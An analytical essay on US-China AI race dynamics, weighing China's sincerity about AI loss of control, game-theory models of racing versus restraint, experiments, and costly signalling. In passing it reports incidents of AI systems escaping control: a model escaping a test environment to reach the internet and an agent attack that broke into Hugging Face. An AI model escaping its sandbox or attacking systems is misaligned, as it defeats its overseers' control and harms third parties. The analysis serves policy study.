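The focus of Chinese regulation is also shifting from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as agents become more common, according to Concordia AI. China had a process for governing the release of advanced models before the Trump administration adopted one, the Los Angeles Times reported. But Lu says China places modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish.

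The Chinese government can make companies comply when it cares enough, as it has shown with political content. If half the leading developers published no safety results for a year, the government probably did not insist that they publish. An American negotiator could therefore apply the second CCTV condition to China and ask Beijing to prove that its rules on loss of control bind Chinese companies.

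### Sincere concern or diplomatic positioning?

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements as evidence that China's concern about human control is sincere. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, if countries continued to compete recklessly. MIRI wants an international halt, so it has a reason to find these statements promising. Its quotation from Xi's speech ends with "always under human control" and omits what he said next, an objection to overstretching national security.

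Documents that Chinese officials write for one another are better evidence. Sheehan and Singer concluded that Framework 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, because earlier work had led to Chinese standards and the regulator released the new version at a national cybersecurity event. Its concern about losing control of AI is therefore unlikely to have been invented for foreign diplomats. The official English translation and the calls for international cooperation show that the drafters also had foreign readers in mind, though probably as a secondary audience.

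The main reason to see China's statements as positioning is that the government has given up so little. Xi's call for human control required no concession from him, and his objection to American restrictions directly served Chinese companies. The offers to developing countries improve China's standing whether or not anyone in Beijing fears losing control of AI. Lu, who thinks the change in tone is meaningful, says it is still unclear whether action will follow.

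The two readings are compatible, because a government can fear a danger and also use it to win an argument. The evidence suggests that the experts and regulators who worked on the framework are sincerely concerned. It is weaker for the top leaders, since Xi has said little about what he means and Chen's article was mostly about foreign enemies. An American negotiator can't infer from either reading how much China would give up to reduce the risk.

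China could settle the matter through actions rather than more speeches. It could turn the framework's advice on human control into a binding standard, test models before release for signs that people could lose control of them, and publish the results even when they embarrassed a Chinese company. It could also use the incident channel to report an accident of its own.

Restrictions on open-weight models would be harder to interpret. Media reports have suggested that China might limit foreign access to some of these models, and Arcesati notes that the motive could be safety or preventing technology from leaking abroad. Preventing leaks would be the more likely motive if China kept a dangerous model from foreigners but let its own companies use it freely. If China also restricted the model at home and lost sales as a result, safety would be a much better explanation.

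## When a shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate

A danger that threatens both the United States and China may not give either a reason to hold back. If each would do better by racing no matter what the other does, both will race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, each side would rather hold back if the other does, but would race if the other raced. Scott Bessent's remark that the United States can't pause because the Chinese won't makes sense in either game. But if China did pause, the United States would keep racing and win in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas in a trust dilemma it would pause too.

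### An invented example

Suppose two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. All the numbers here are invented. If both hold back, each gets 50 points. If one wins the race safely, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both race, they are equally likely to win. A catastrophe leaves both with −100, whoever caused it.

In the first row, both governments estimate the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if one state races and 20 per cent if both do. A state that races alone has a 90 per cent chance of getting 100 and a 10 per cent chance of getting −100, which averages 80. The other rows use higher estimates.

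| Chance of catastrophe with one racer / with two | Race alone | Hold back while the rival races | Both race | Both hold back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 80 | −10 | 20 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% / 40% | 40 | −30 | −10 | 50 | Trust dilemma |
| 30% / 60% | 40 | −30 | −40 | 50 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

At 10 and 20 per cent, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 80 rather than 50 if the rival shows restraint, and 20 rather than −10 if the rival races. Both states therefore race, and each gets 20 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had shown restraint.

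If the danger is 30 per cent with one racer and 40 per cent with two, racing alone is worth 40 and mutual restraint is worth 50, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same. A state that expects its rival to race will race too, because racing is then worth −10 and restraint −30. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 50*p* − 30(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 40*p* − 10(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds. If the danger with two racers is 60 per cent instead, a state does better to hold back even when its rival races.

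With these payoffs, racing against a restrained rival is worthwhile until the risk of catastrophe from a lone racer reaches 25 per cent. The researchers' median estimate for loss of control, 10 per cent, is well below that. But the cutoff falls as the catastrophe gets worse. If a catastrophe had a payoff of −500, estimates of 10 and 20 per cent would be enough to make restraint best whatever the rival did.

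The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose the United States puts it at 30 per cent if one side races and 40 per cent if both do, while China puts it at 10 and 20. China will race whatever the United States does. The United States can then expect −30 if it holds back and −10 if it races, so it races too, despite its greater fear. If it instead put the risks at 30 and 60 per cent, it would hold back, and China would race alone with an expected payoff of 80 by its own estimate. A worried government therefore has a strong reason to convince its rival of the danger, but the rival has reason to question its motives.

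### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) examines how a second player changes the danger. In his game, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1, the other gets nothing from it, and both suffer an expected damage of *r*.

If the risks add up, two starts do each player damage of 2*r*. A player that starts gains 1 and loses *r*, whatever the other does, so each player starts if *r* is below 1. Because neither player's best choice depends on the other's, this version never produces a trust dilemma. When *r* is 3/4, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and both players end up with −1/2 when they could have had zero if neither had started. When *r* is 1/4, both start and both benefit. When *r* is 3/2, neither should start.

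At the other extreme, a second player adds nothing to the risk. This would be the case if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Once one player has started, the other faces the full danger anyway and may as well start too and collect the benefit. With *r* at 3/2, each player gets zero if neither starts, −1/2 if both do, and −3/2 if it holds back alone. This is a trust dilemma, and holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than 1/*r* likely to do the same. Here that threshold is again two-thirds. If *r* were 10, it would be one in ten.

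Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. He compares the case where risks don't add up to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour lights candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, since the house will burn down anyway if it is flammable. But it would be odd for them to end up lighting candles when the obvious default is not to. The best explanation he can find is that they got used to burning tiny candles safely, and now only huge ones are for sale. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead with weaker systems, and expect everyone to continue.

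How much a second laboratory adds to the risk depends partly on what might go wrong. If two laboratories use similar methods, they may share the same flaw, and the second then adds little danger. Accidents like the Hugging Face break-in add to the total, because each laboratory can have its own. Competition may also make both laboratories less careful, so that together they are more than twice as dangerous as one alone.

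People who believe that any superintelligence would escape control, as many at MIRI do, think a second project adds little to the danger once a rival has its own. Holding back then helps only if the rival also holds back, so the problem is one of trust. But they consider the damage so great that even a small chance of the rival's restraint would justify holding back. Someone who mainly fears separate accidents, where each project adds its own risk, should expect a prisoner's dilemma if the danger is moderate, because each state would do better by racing whatever the other does. If the danger is large, each state has reason to hold back even if it doesn't trust the other.

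Conitzer's game has only one measure of danger, which both players share, and a single button to press. He acknowledges that real AI development proceeds in small steps, and suggests that people could create a clear-cut decision by defining a red line.

### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that under these assumptions, building superintelligence would risk war with rivals, loss of control and a coup by the few people in charge of it, so each state would prefer that nobody built it.

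To illustrate a trust dilemma, Katzke and Futerman assign each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its restrained rival gets 0. (Their printed table fits the argument only if the second player's payoff is listed first.) With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11 per cent) of doing the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on compliance could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

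Katzke and Futerman also describe a case, however, in which the risk of losing control would not stop a state from building superintelligence. The United States is close to building it and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, an outcome it considers as bad as human extinction. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with survival would go ahead. By the same reasoning, the United States would stop only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence.

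The required confidence can be 11 per cent or 90 per cent, depending on the numbers assumed. Katzke and Futerman make a reasonable case that two frightened states would face a trust dilemma, but their case that a little trust would solve it is weaker. Their argument also depends on AI giving the winner a decisive military advantage. If AI improved gradually and rivals kept up, losing control might be less dangerous, but there would also be less to gain from winning.

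In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs one at a time. At first, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, a mutual race 2, racing alone 4, and being left behind 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1, because haste increases several separate dangers, including war, misuse and AI that takes power for itself. Making AI systems do what their developers intend would remove only some of these dangers.

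This makes the race worse for both states but gives neither a reason to stop, since a payoff of 1 is still better than 0. Many warnings about AI have the same limitation. They show that the outcome would be terrible if both states race, but a state deciding whether to race needs to know whether it would do better by holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival slightly behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the project, so the winner might not come to dominate anyone. They point out that racing is then no longer clearly the better choice against a restrained rival, since racing alone and mutual restraint are worth the same. But a state with these payoffs never does worse by racing, and does better if the other side races, so a nervous government would still race. Any further drawback to racing alone, such as sanctions,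 would turn the game into a trust dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race. They also did not think the countries were racing to human-level AI when they wrote. Governments were investing little in frontier research, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. That argument was stronger in 2025 than it is today, because Donald Trump now openly treats AI as a contest to be won.

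### Leaders, followers and hidden progress

Real rivals are rarely equally advanced, and they can change course over time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models one state that leads and another that lags. Each can race, which carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause, which is safe but slows it down. The result depends on the size of the lead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with winning, and how certain the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence.

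If both states consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause. If they don't, and they are nearly tied, both race, because cutting a few corners could decide who wins. Between these cases, the model produces either a trust dilemma or what Roussel and colleagues call subversion. In subversion, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake.

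Some people want the United States to build a larger lead in AI and use it to slow down. A larger lead would reduce the temptation to race that comes from being almost level, but China might still see an American pause as an opportunity. It would be less likely to do so if it also feared catastrophe, or if winning the race brought less of an advantage.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern is rising. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to what leaders in Beijing believe. They base the 15 per cent on surveys that asked about AI in general, not about the extra danger of racing. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The model may still be right, but it shows only when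 a pause would suit both states, not that they have reached that point.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking companies that can continuously adjust how fast they develop AI. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research raises the highest safe level of AI capability at a steady rate. The further the more capable company's AI exceeds that level, the more likely a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

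Both companies race when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At levels in between, either can last, so two pairs of companies facing the same danger could behave differently because they expect different things of each other. Pacing is easier to sustain if safety research is quick and companies care more about future profits, but even very fast safety research would not rule out a race.

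When companies pace themselves in this model, the one that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may go some distance past the safety line before it waits. The leader can reduce the danger on its own by waiting, because the risk depends only on the most advanced system and the pause gives safety research time to catch up. Each company may also hold back today because it expects a damaging race later if it doesn't. A one-off choice like the one in the invented example leaves out this incentive.

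Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In another version of the model, each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A company that breaks away can then build a larger lead before the other responds, so longer delays make cheating more attractive. Governments face a similar delay because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. The model also assumes that both companies know exactly where the safety line is, which no AI company does.

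*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion from a model in which nearly all the benefit goes to the winner. In that model, making the potential catastrophe worse widens the range of conditions in which the players deploy advanced AI even though they expect to lose by it. Part of this is almost arithmetic, because a worse catastrophe turns more races into expected losses. The more important claim is that the prospect of those losses doesn't discourage the players from racing.

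Conitzer's game helps explain why fear can fail to stop a race. If one player's start creates the full risk and the other's adds nothing, both starting is a stable outcome however large the damage, because neither can prevent it by holding back alone. A greater danger then helps only if the players can hold back together. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed legal liability would deter unsafe deployment, but no court could impose it on the United States and China.

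### How people behave in a race

In the models, players calculate the danger and act on it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people respond to risk and competition. They recruited 338 people online and matched them in pairs, and each person ran a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The company ahead at the end won a prize.

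A winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. It was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a player who chose Unsafe every time.

The results did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either.

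The rival's behaviour was a much better predictor. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next would be nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe instead of Safe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The link with being ahead also disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han found all these patterns while exploring the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

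The experiment provides little evidence about whether a shared danger can end a race, because the players did not share the risk. A player who lost the race suffered no setback, and one player's recklessness could not destroy the other's earnings. The experiment does suggest that people copy a rival's carelessness even when they bear the risk themselves. An agreement might therefore need to stop small breaches early, before each side starts using the other's conduct to justify its own.

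### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Experiments on climate change come closer to testing whether people cooperate to avoid a shared catastrophe. In games published in 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied what players knew about a dangerous threshold the group had to avoid crossing. Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain where the threshold lay, but uncertainty about how much they would lose by crossing it did little harm.

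A later experiment by the same researchers, described in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), shows how precise the players' knowledge had to be. Players in groups of ten could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Players could first propose a target and make pledges, but neither was binding.

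| What players knew about the number of chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 |

The pattern arose because uncertainty about the threshold turned a coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma. When the group needed exactly 150 chips and had 149, a player could spend €1 on an expensive chip to avoid losing €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range reduced the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point. That chip still cost €1 but was worth only €0.20 to its buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the €0.05 payment). It was worth €2 to all ten players together, so buying it made sense for the group but not for any one member.

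When the range was only 145 to 155, one chip reduced the chance of disaster by about ten percentage points. That was worth €1.50 to its buyer, so selfish players had a reason to buy, though most groups still failed. When the range was 140 to 160, the reduction was worth about €0.75, which was less than the price of a chip.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning partway through a game could help a group avoid a shared loss. They put 240 people in groups of six and gave each person $40 to contribute or keep over ten rounds. If a group contributed less than a threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of the money they had kept. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others between $108 and $132.

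The more precise warning increased cooperation and made catastrophe less common, though not reliably. The less precise one did not have this effect. In this and similar experiments, people who don't know the threshold tend to pledge less than they say the group needs and then contribute less than they pledged.

AI researchers can't give a warning nearly that precise. Conitzer describes how a working group at an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. Some members wanted better cybersecurity first, while others wanted a deep understanding of how to align much more advanced systems with what is good for humanity. Conitzer thinks they differed because they were imagining different outcomes, from an AI that is better at hacking to one that people could not understand at all.

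In the climate games, players knew the range of possible values and that each was equally likely. Evidence is mixed on whether groups do worse when the odds are completely unknown. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews earlier experiments and reports that groups did better with known odds in some studies and no differently in others.

Given these results, vague warnings are a poor basis for a binding limit. If a government knows only that AI becomes uncontrollable somewhere beyond today's systems, each month of further development seems to add little risk and may bring a large benefit. Two rival governments can both reason this way every month. Learning that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought might not change their behaviour much if they still didn't know how close it was.

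Negotiators could choose an exact line of their own, like the training limits in the MIRI draft treaty. Because crossing that line wouldn't set off a catastrophe, a breach would matter only if the other side noticed and responded, for example by resuming its own training. An agreed line would therefore help most where a breach was easy to see and the rival's response was damaging to the side that crossed the line.

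Dividing a treaty into stages might also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Milinski and others in which groups of six had a modestly better chance of avoiding the final catastrophe when they had to reach an intermediate target halfway through the game. Those players knew the final threshold, so the result is only weak evidence for a staged treaty. Two governments also have an advantage over a group of ten, because each receives about half the benefit of its own restraint rather than a tenth.

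### What the models leave out

In these games, each state has one set of preferences and makes one decision. In the United States, however, the president, Congress and several competing companies all affect how fast AI develops, and they want different things. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that if the market is large enough, companies race even when they expect reaching human-level AI to leave them worse off. A government could therefore want restraint while its companies raced. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies care only about their own profits, and the two economists note that pacing would be easier if companies also considered the wider harm to society.

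Role-playing exercises give some idea of how conflicts within each side affect agreements between rivals. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games in which players took the parts of the American and Chinese governments and of AI companies. In the games, companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it less priority internally, and American elections disrupted long-term plans. Deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

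These are the recollections of three people who ran the games, and the players were not heads of state. The games are partly meant to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which may influence how they play. Still, the games show how an agreement that suits two imaginary states can fail when a company cheats or a new president abandons it.

In most of the models, a catastrophe also hurts both sides equally. That is true of extinction, but a limited loss of control could shut down one country's hospitals and power grid while barely affecting the other's. In the invented example with risks of 30 and 40 per cent, suppose China's loss from a catastrophe were 50 instead of 100. Racing alone would then be worth 55 to China, more than mutual restraint, and it would also do better by racing if the United States raced. China would race, and the United States would follow. Two governments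 could therefore agree on the probabilities and still fail to cooperate because one expected to suffer less.

Leaders may also compare defeat with catastrophe differently from what the models assume. In the example, losing the race scores zero and a catastrophe scores −100. Suppose a president thought defeat was just as bad as catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe were 30 per cent when one side raced and 40 per cent when both did, the president would need to be about 86 per cent sure of the rival's restraint, instead of two-thirds, for restraint to be the better choice. If the risk when both raced were 60 per cent, restraint would be better only if the rival was likely enough to show restraint too, whereas with the example's scores it is better whatever the rival does.

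People who think the first state with human-level AI will gain an advantage seem to favour bolder action. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises about the arrival of such AI, participants who held this view called for a more aggressive American response. The exercises did not test how leaders would weigh that advantage against a chance of extinction.

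Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who worried that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A leader who agreed with Compton would need much less assurance from a rival before holding back. But Katzke and Futerman expect states to put their own survival first.

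## Whether rivals believe each other's warnings

A warning about AI helps a negotiation only if the other government thinks it is sincere. If American officials say that nobody can control superintelligence, Chinese officials may conclude that the Americans only want to slow China down. The warning could then make China race harder, because its officials would assume that whatever the Americans want them to give up must be valuable.

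### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when a false one would be no harder to send than a true one. Cheap talk works well between people who both gain from honesty, such as two ship captains agreeing by radio on which side to pass, but badly between rivals. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science article, treats this as a credibility problem, in which people can't convincingly reveal what only they know when others can see they would gain by lying.

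The country in the lead would gain a lot by lying about the danger of AI. In a hypothetical race to build superintelligence with no risk of catastrophe, the United States would get 100 points by racing alone and an average of 50 if China raced too. A false warning that scared China into holding back would therefore be worth 50 points to the United States. China would gain in the same way from an American pause, so each state has reason to doubt the other's warnings.

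A costly signal is an act that someone who did not hold the stated belief would be unlikely to take. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that an honest sender need not lose anything by the act, as long as a dishonest one would.

Some more invented numbers show the difference. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that American fear is sincere. It expects a sincere government to issue a public warning 90 per cent of the time and an insincere one 80 per cent of the time. A warning should then raise China's estimate only to about 53 per cent. Suppose instead that Washington halts the largest American training run. China thinks a sincere government would do this 30 per cent of the time and an insincere one 5 per cent, so its estimate should rise from 50 to about 86 per cent. If China had started at 10 per cent, the same halt would raise its estimate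 only to 40 per cent, so a very distrustful rival may need to see several such acts.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building test facilities.
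- Installment costs continue into the future, as when a government keeps accounting for the chips in its data centres.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can recover some of them later. One example is investment in models whose workings people can understand.

Yoder argues that reassuring a rival is harder than threatening it, for reasons that apply closely to AI. A rising state may cooperate only because stronger states constrain it, so China's calls for restraint while it is behind are weak evidence of what it would do in the lead. Reassuring a rival also tends to make even an honest state more vulnerable. An American government that was sincerely afraid might still refuse to halt a training run because China could overtake the United States, and refusing would make it look insincere. Finally, the rival may not know which concern motivated an act.

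### Why each side doubts the other

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". Sullivan (2026) adds in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the two governments took more than a year to agree on one statement about human control of nuclear weapons, though few reasonable people would object to it. Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, and talks with the Americans would open a visible gap between Beijing and Moscow.

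Sullivan had given Chinese officials a reason for their suspicion. Ryan Hass writes in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* that Sullivan justified the October 2022 chip controls by the need to "maintain as large a lead as possible" over China. When the same administration proposed restraint on safety grounds, a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether it was still trying to keep that lead.

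Chinese state media have made two different accusations against Anthropic. China Daily ran an opinion article calling Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The CCTV post that set conditions for the September talks instead said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that Anthropic "genuinely believes it is right" and that this lack of self-doubt was the greatest danger of all. The post argued that if an American company can define what is safe, its competitors will always be on the unsafe side. A sacrifice that an insincere company wouldn't make could answer China Daily's accusation but not CCTV's, because CCTV already accepts that Anthropic is sincere and objects to it setting the rules.

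Americans have doubts about China too. Matt Sheehan told the Los Angeles Times that people in Washington find it hard to believe China is not pursuing AGI. They wonder whether its focus on practical applications is a "fake out" for a programme hidden in the mountains. Daniel Remler, who attended the Geneva talks, also doubts that Beijing is uninterested in AGI. He thinks China is behind because it lacks chips, and notes that some Chinese laboratory leaders have said they may never catch up. Sullivan, however, thinks Chinese leaders really are less convinced that AGI is coming.

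Americans also worry that Beijing will plead weakness to get easier terms. Many in Washington believe Beijing benefited from doing this when it joined the World Trade Organization and in cybersecurity talks with the Obama administration. Denials do little to calm such fears, because a country with a secret programme would also deny having one.

Suspicion of this kind has been wrong before. In the Brookings collection, R. David Edelman recalls that around 2020, serious defence officials in both capitals were nearly convinced that the other country was putting AI on or close to the nuclear button. They suspected this even though everyone knew the AI of the time was unreliable.

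### What recent acts cost

The table sorts what the two countries have done by what it would cost someone who did not believe AI was dangerous.

| Act | Cost to someone who saw no danger | Other possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| The US government restricts new American models | High: lost sales and slower adoption | Keeping a hacking tool away from enemies |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause training | Moderate: lost time against competitors | Repairing a security fault |
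| Companies disclose incidents | Moderate: investigations and embarrassment | Getting ahead of a leak, or showing off a powerful model |
| Chinese companies publish open-weight models | Low to moderate: lost revenue | Winning users abroad |
| Both governments pursue the lead | None | None needed |

The restrictions on American models are the best evidence that the US government is worried about AI. The administration had promised to let the industry operate freely, then took Anthropic's Fable model offline. But it was worried about people using the new models to attack computers, rather than about losing control of the models. A Chinese official could also conclude that the US wanted to keep a weapon for itself.

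China has also delayed its companies' models. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan recalls that companies held back releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the first rules for generative AI. Most of the testing required since then concerns political content and social issues. The delays show that Beijing will accept commercial losses to keep control of information, but they are little evidence of whether it fears losing control of AI.

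The training pauses are weaker evidence because, as the Center for American Progress notes, the companies largely resumed training after strengthening their safeguards. Any sensible company would pause to fix a security fault after its software had broken into someone else's computers.

Some people dismissed OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack as a marketing stunt. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calls this ridiculous because OpenAI took days to notice the attack and because law enforcement became involved. A guest on a Tech Policy Press podcast said that no laboratory would want such an incident. The attack was bad publicity, but OpenAI had little choice about disclosing it, because the victim had already found the break-in. Anthropic was freer to stay silent in April 2026, when it disclosed that its model Mythos had escaped from a test environment and reached the internet.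 That disclosure is therefore stronger evidence of the company's honesty, though it also advertised the model's capabilities.

China's open-weight releases are some evidence against a hidden programme to reach superintelligence first, because a government with that aim would be foolish to let its companies give away their best models. But a government that seriously feared losing control would also hesitate to let them publish models that nobody can recall. The companies give up revenue by releasing their models. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In return, China gains influence. About 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium podcast.

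Each side's pursuit of the lead makes its warnings harder to believe. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, said that "every month counts" because the United States was only six to nine months ahead. American officials may still fear losing control of AI, because in a trust dilemma even a frightened government races if it expects its rival to. But a government without that fear would also race, so the racing gives Beijing no reassurance that the fear is real.

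The two presidents have also done little to bind themselves. No published statement includes the agreement on military AI that Bessent described, so either leader could break it and deny having made it.

### Showing China what went wrong

Helen Toner, who directs CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, suggests getting around the problem of trust by honestly showing what Americans are observing and what they are doing about it. The Center for American Progress quotes her as calling this "a huge way to influence China." She considers the Hugging Face attack the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. In Fortune, Toner (2026) called it an "open secret" among developers that they had long expected such an incident and still did not know how to prevent one. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical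 briefing on the attack and then take questions.

This approach is promising because Chinese engineers can check the warning themselves instead of trusting the Americans. They can examine the published records, look for gaps, and see whether their own agents behave the same way. The warning is also more credible because it requires the Americans to admit a failure, and people rarely invent failures of their own.

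In August, OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports in Chinese as well as English. Three days later Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published an article that drew heavily on them. ChinaTalk describes the article's tone as strong but neutral and technical. The article said that AI safety researchers could no longer avoid the question of how to stop groups of agents from amplifying risk together.

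Other Chinese outlets presented the incident as a national success. State-led accounts on Weibo, a social network, promoted hashtags saying that OpenAI had lost control and that Hugging Face had asked a Chinese model for help. Hugging Face's head of machine learning said that the model, GLM-5.2, helped contain the attack. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both investigations closely, found no evidence that open models provided significant defence during the attack. Hugging Face seems to have used GLM-5.2 mainly to work out afterwards what had happened.

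Chinese security experts took the danger seriously but proposed their own remedies. A co-founder of Qihoo 360, a large cybersecurity company, wanted strict limits on how long agents can run and what they can access. He also wanted Chinese hospitals and banks to use models they control themselves. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under China's industry ministry, said people must use AI to fight AI. Neither asked for slower development. Toner's approach may therefore persuade China that agents are dangerous without persuading it to accept an American remedy. That would justify an incident channel but not a limit on training.

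China might not share information about AI accidents even if the United States did. According to Trivium, China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information after a serious AI incident. American openness could still make Chinese developers more careful, but it would not help Americans learn about accidents in China.

### Whether fear weakens a bargaining hand

Yoder distinguishes reassurance, in which a state tries to show that its goals are compatible with its rival's, from coercive bargaining, in which it exaggerates their differences to win concessions. A government that admits to fearing AI reassures its rival that it would like both of them to stop, but it also reveals how badly it wants a deal.

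In the invented example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent when one state races and 20 per cent when both do. Mutual restraint is then worth 30 points more to each state than a mutual race. If the risks are 30 and 40 per cent, the difference is 60 points. China could therefore demand more, such as looser chip controls, from an American government that admitted it believed the higher estimates.

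Extreme fear also stops the United States from credibly threatening to resume racing if China cheats. At 30 and 60 per cent, the United States does better to hold back even if China races. At 30 and 40 per cent, the threat is credible because racing would be its best reply.

If an American warning about losing control of AI convinces China, China will want a deal just as badly, and neither side will have the advantage. Voicing fear weakens a state's bargaining position mainly when its rival hears the fear but does not share it. This is a reason to present evidence with the warning rather than hide the fear. The Geneva talks of 2024 may have gone wrong in this way. When the Chinese delegation brought up export controls, it may have been stating what it wanted in return for a deal, or it may not have believed the Americans.

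Pressure also has to come with a believable promise to hold back if the other side complies. Yoder cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person trusts you not to shoot once they stop. The American chip rule of November 2026 came with no public promise of that kind.

### Fallout and the test ban

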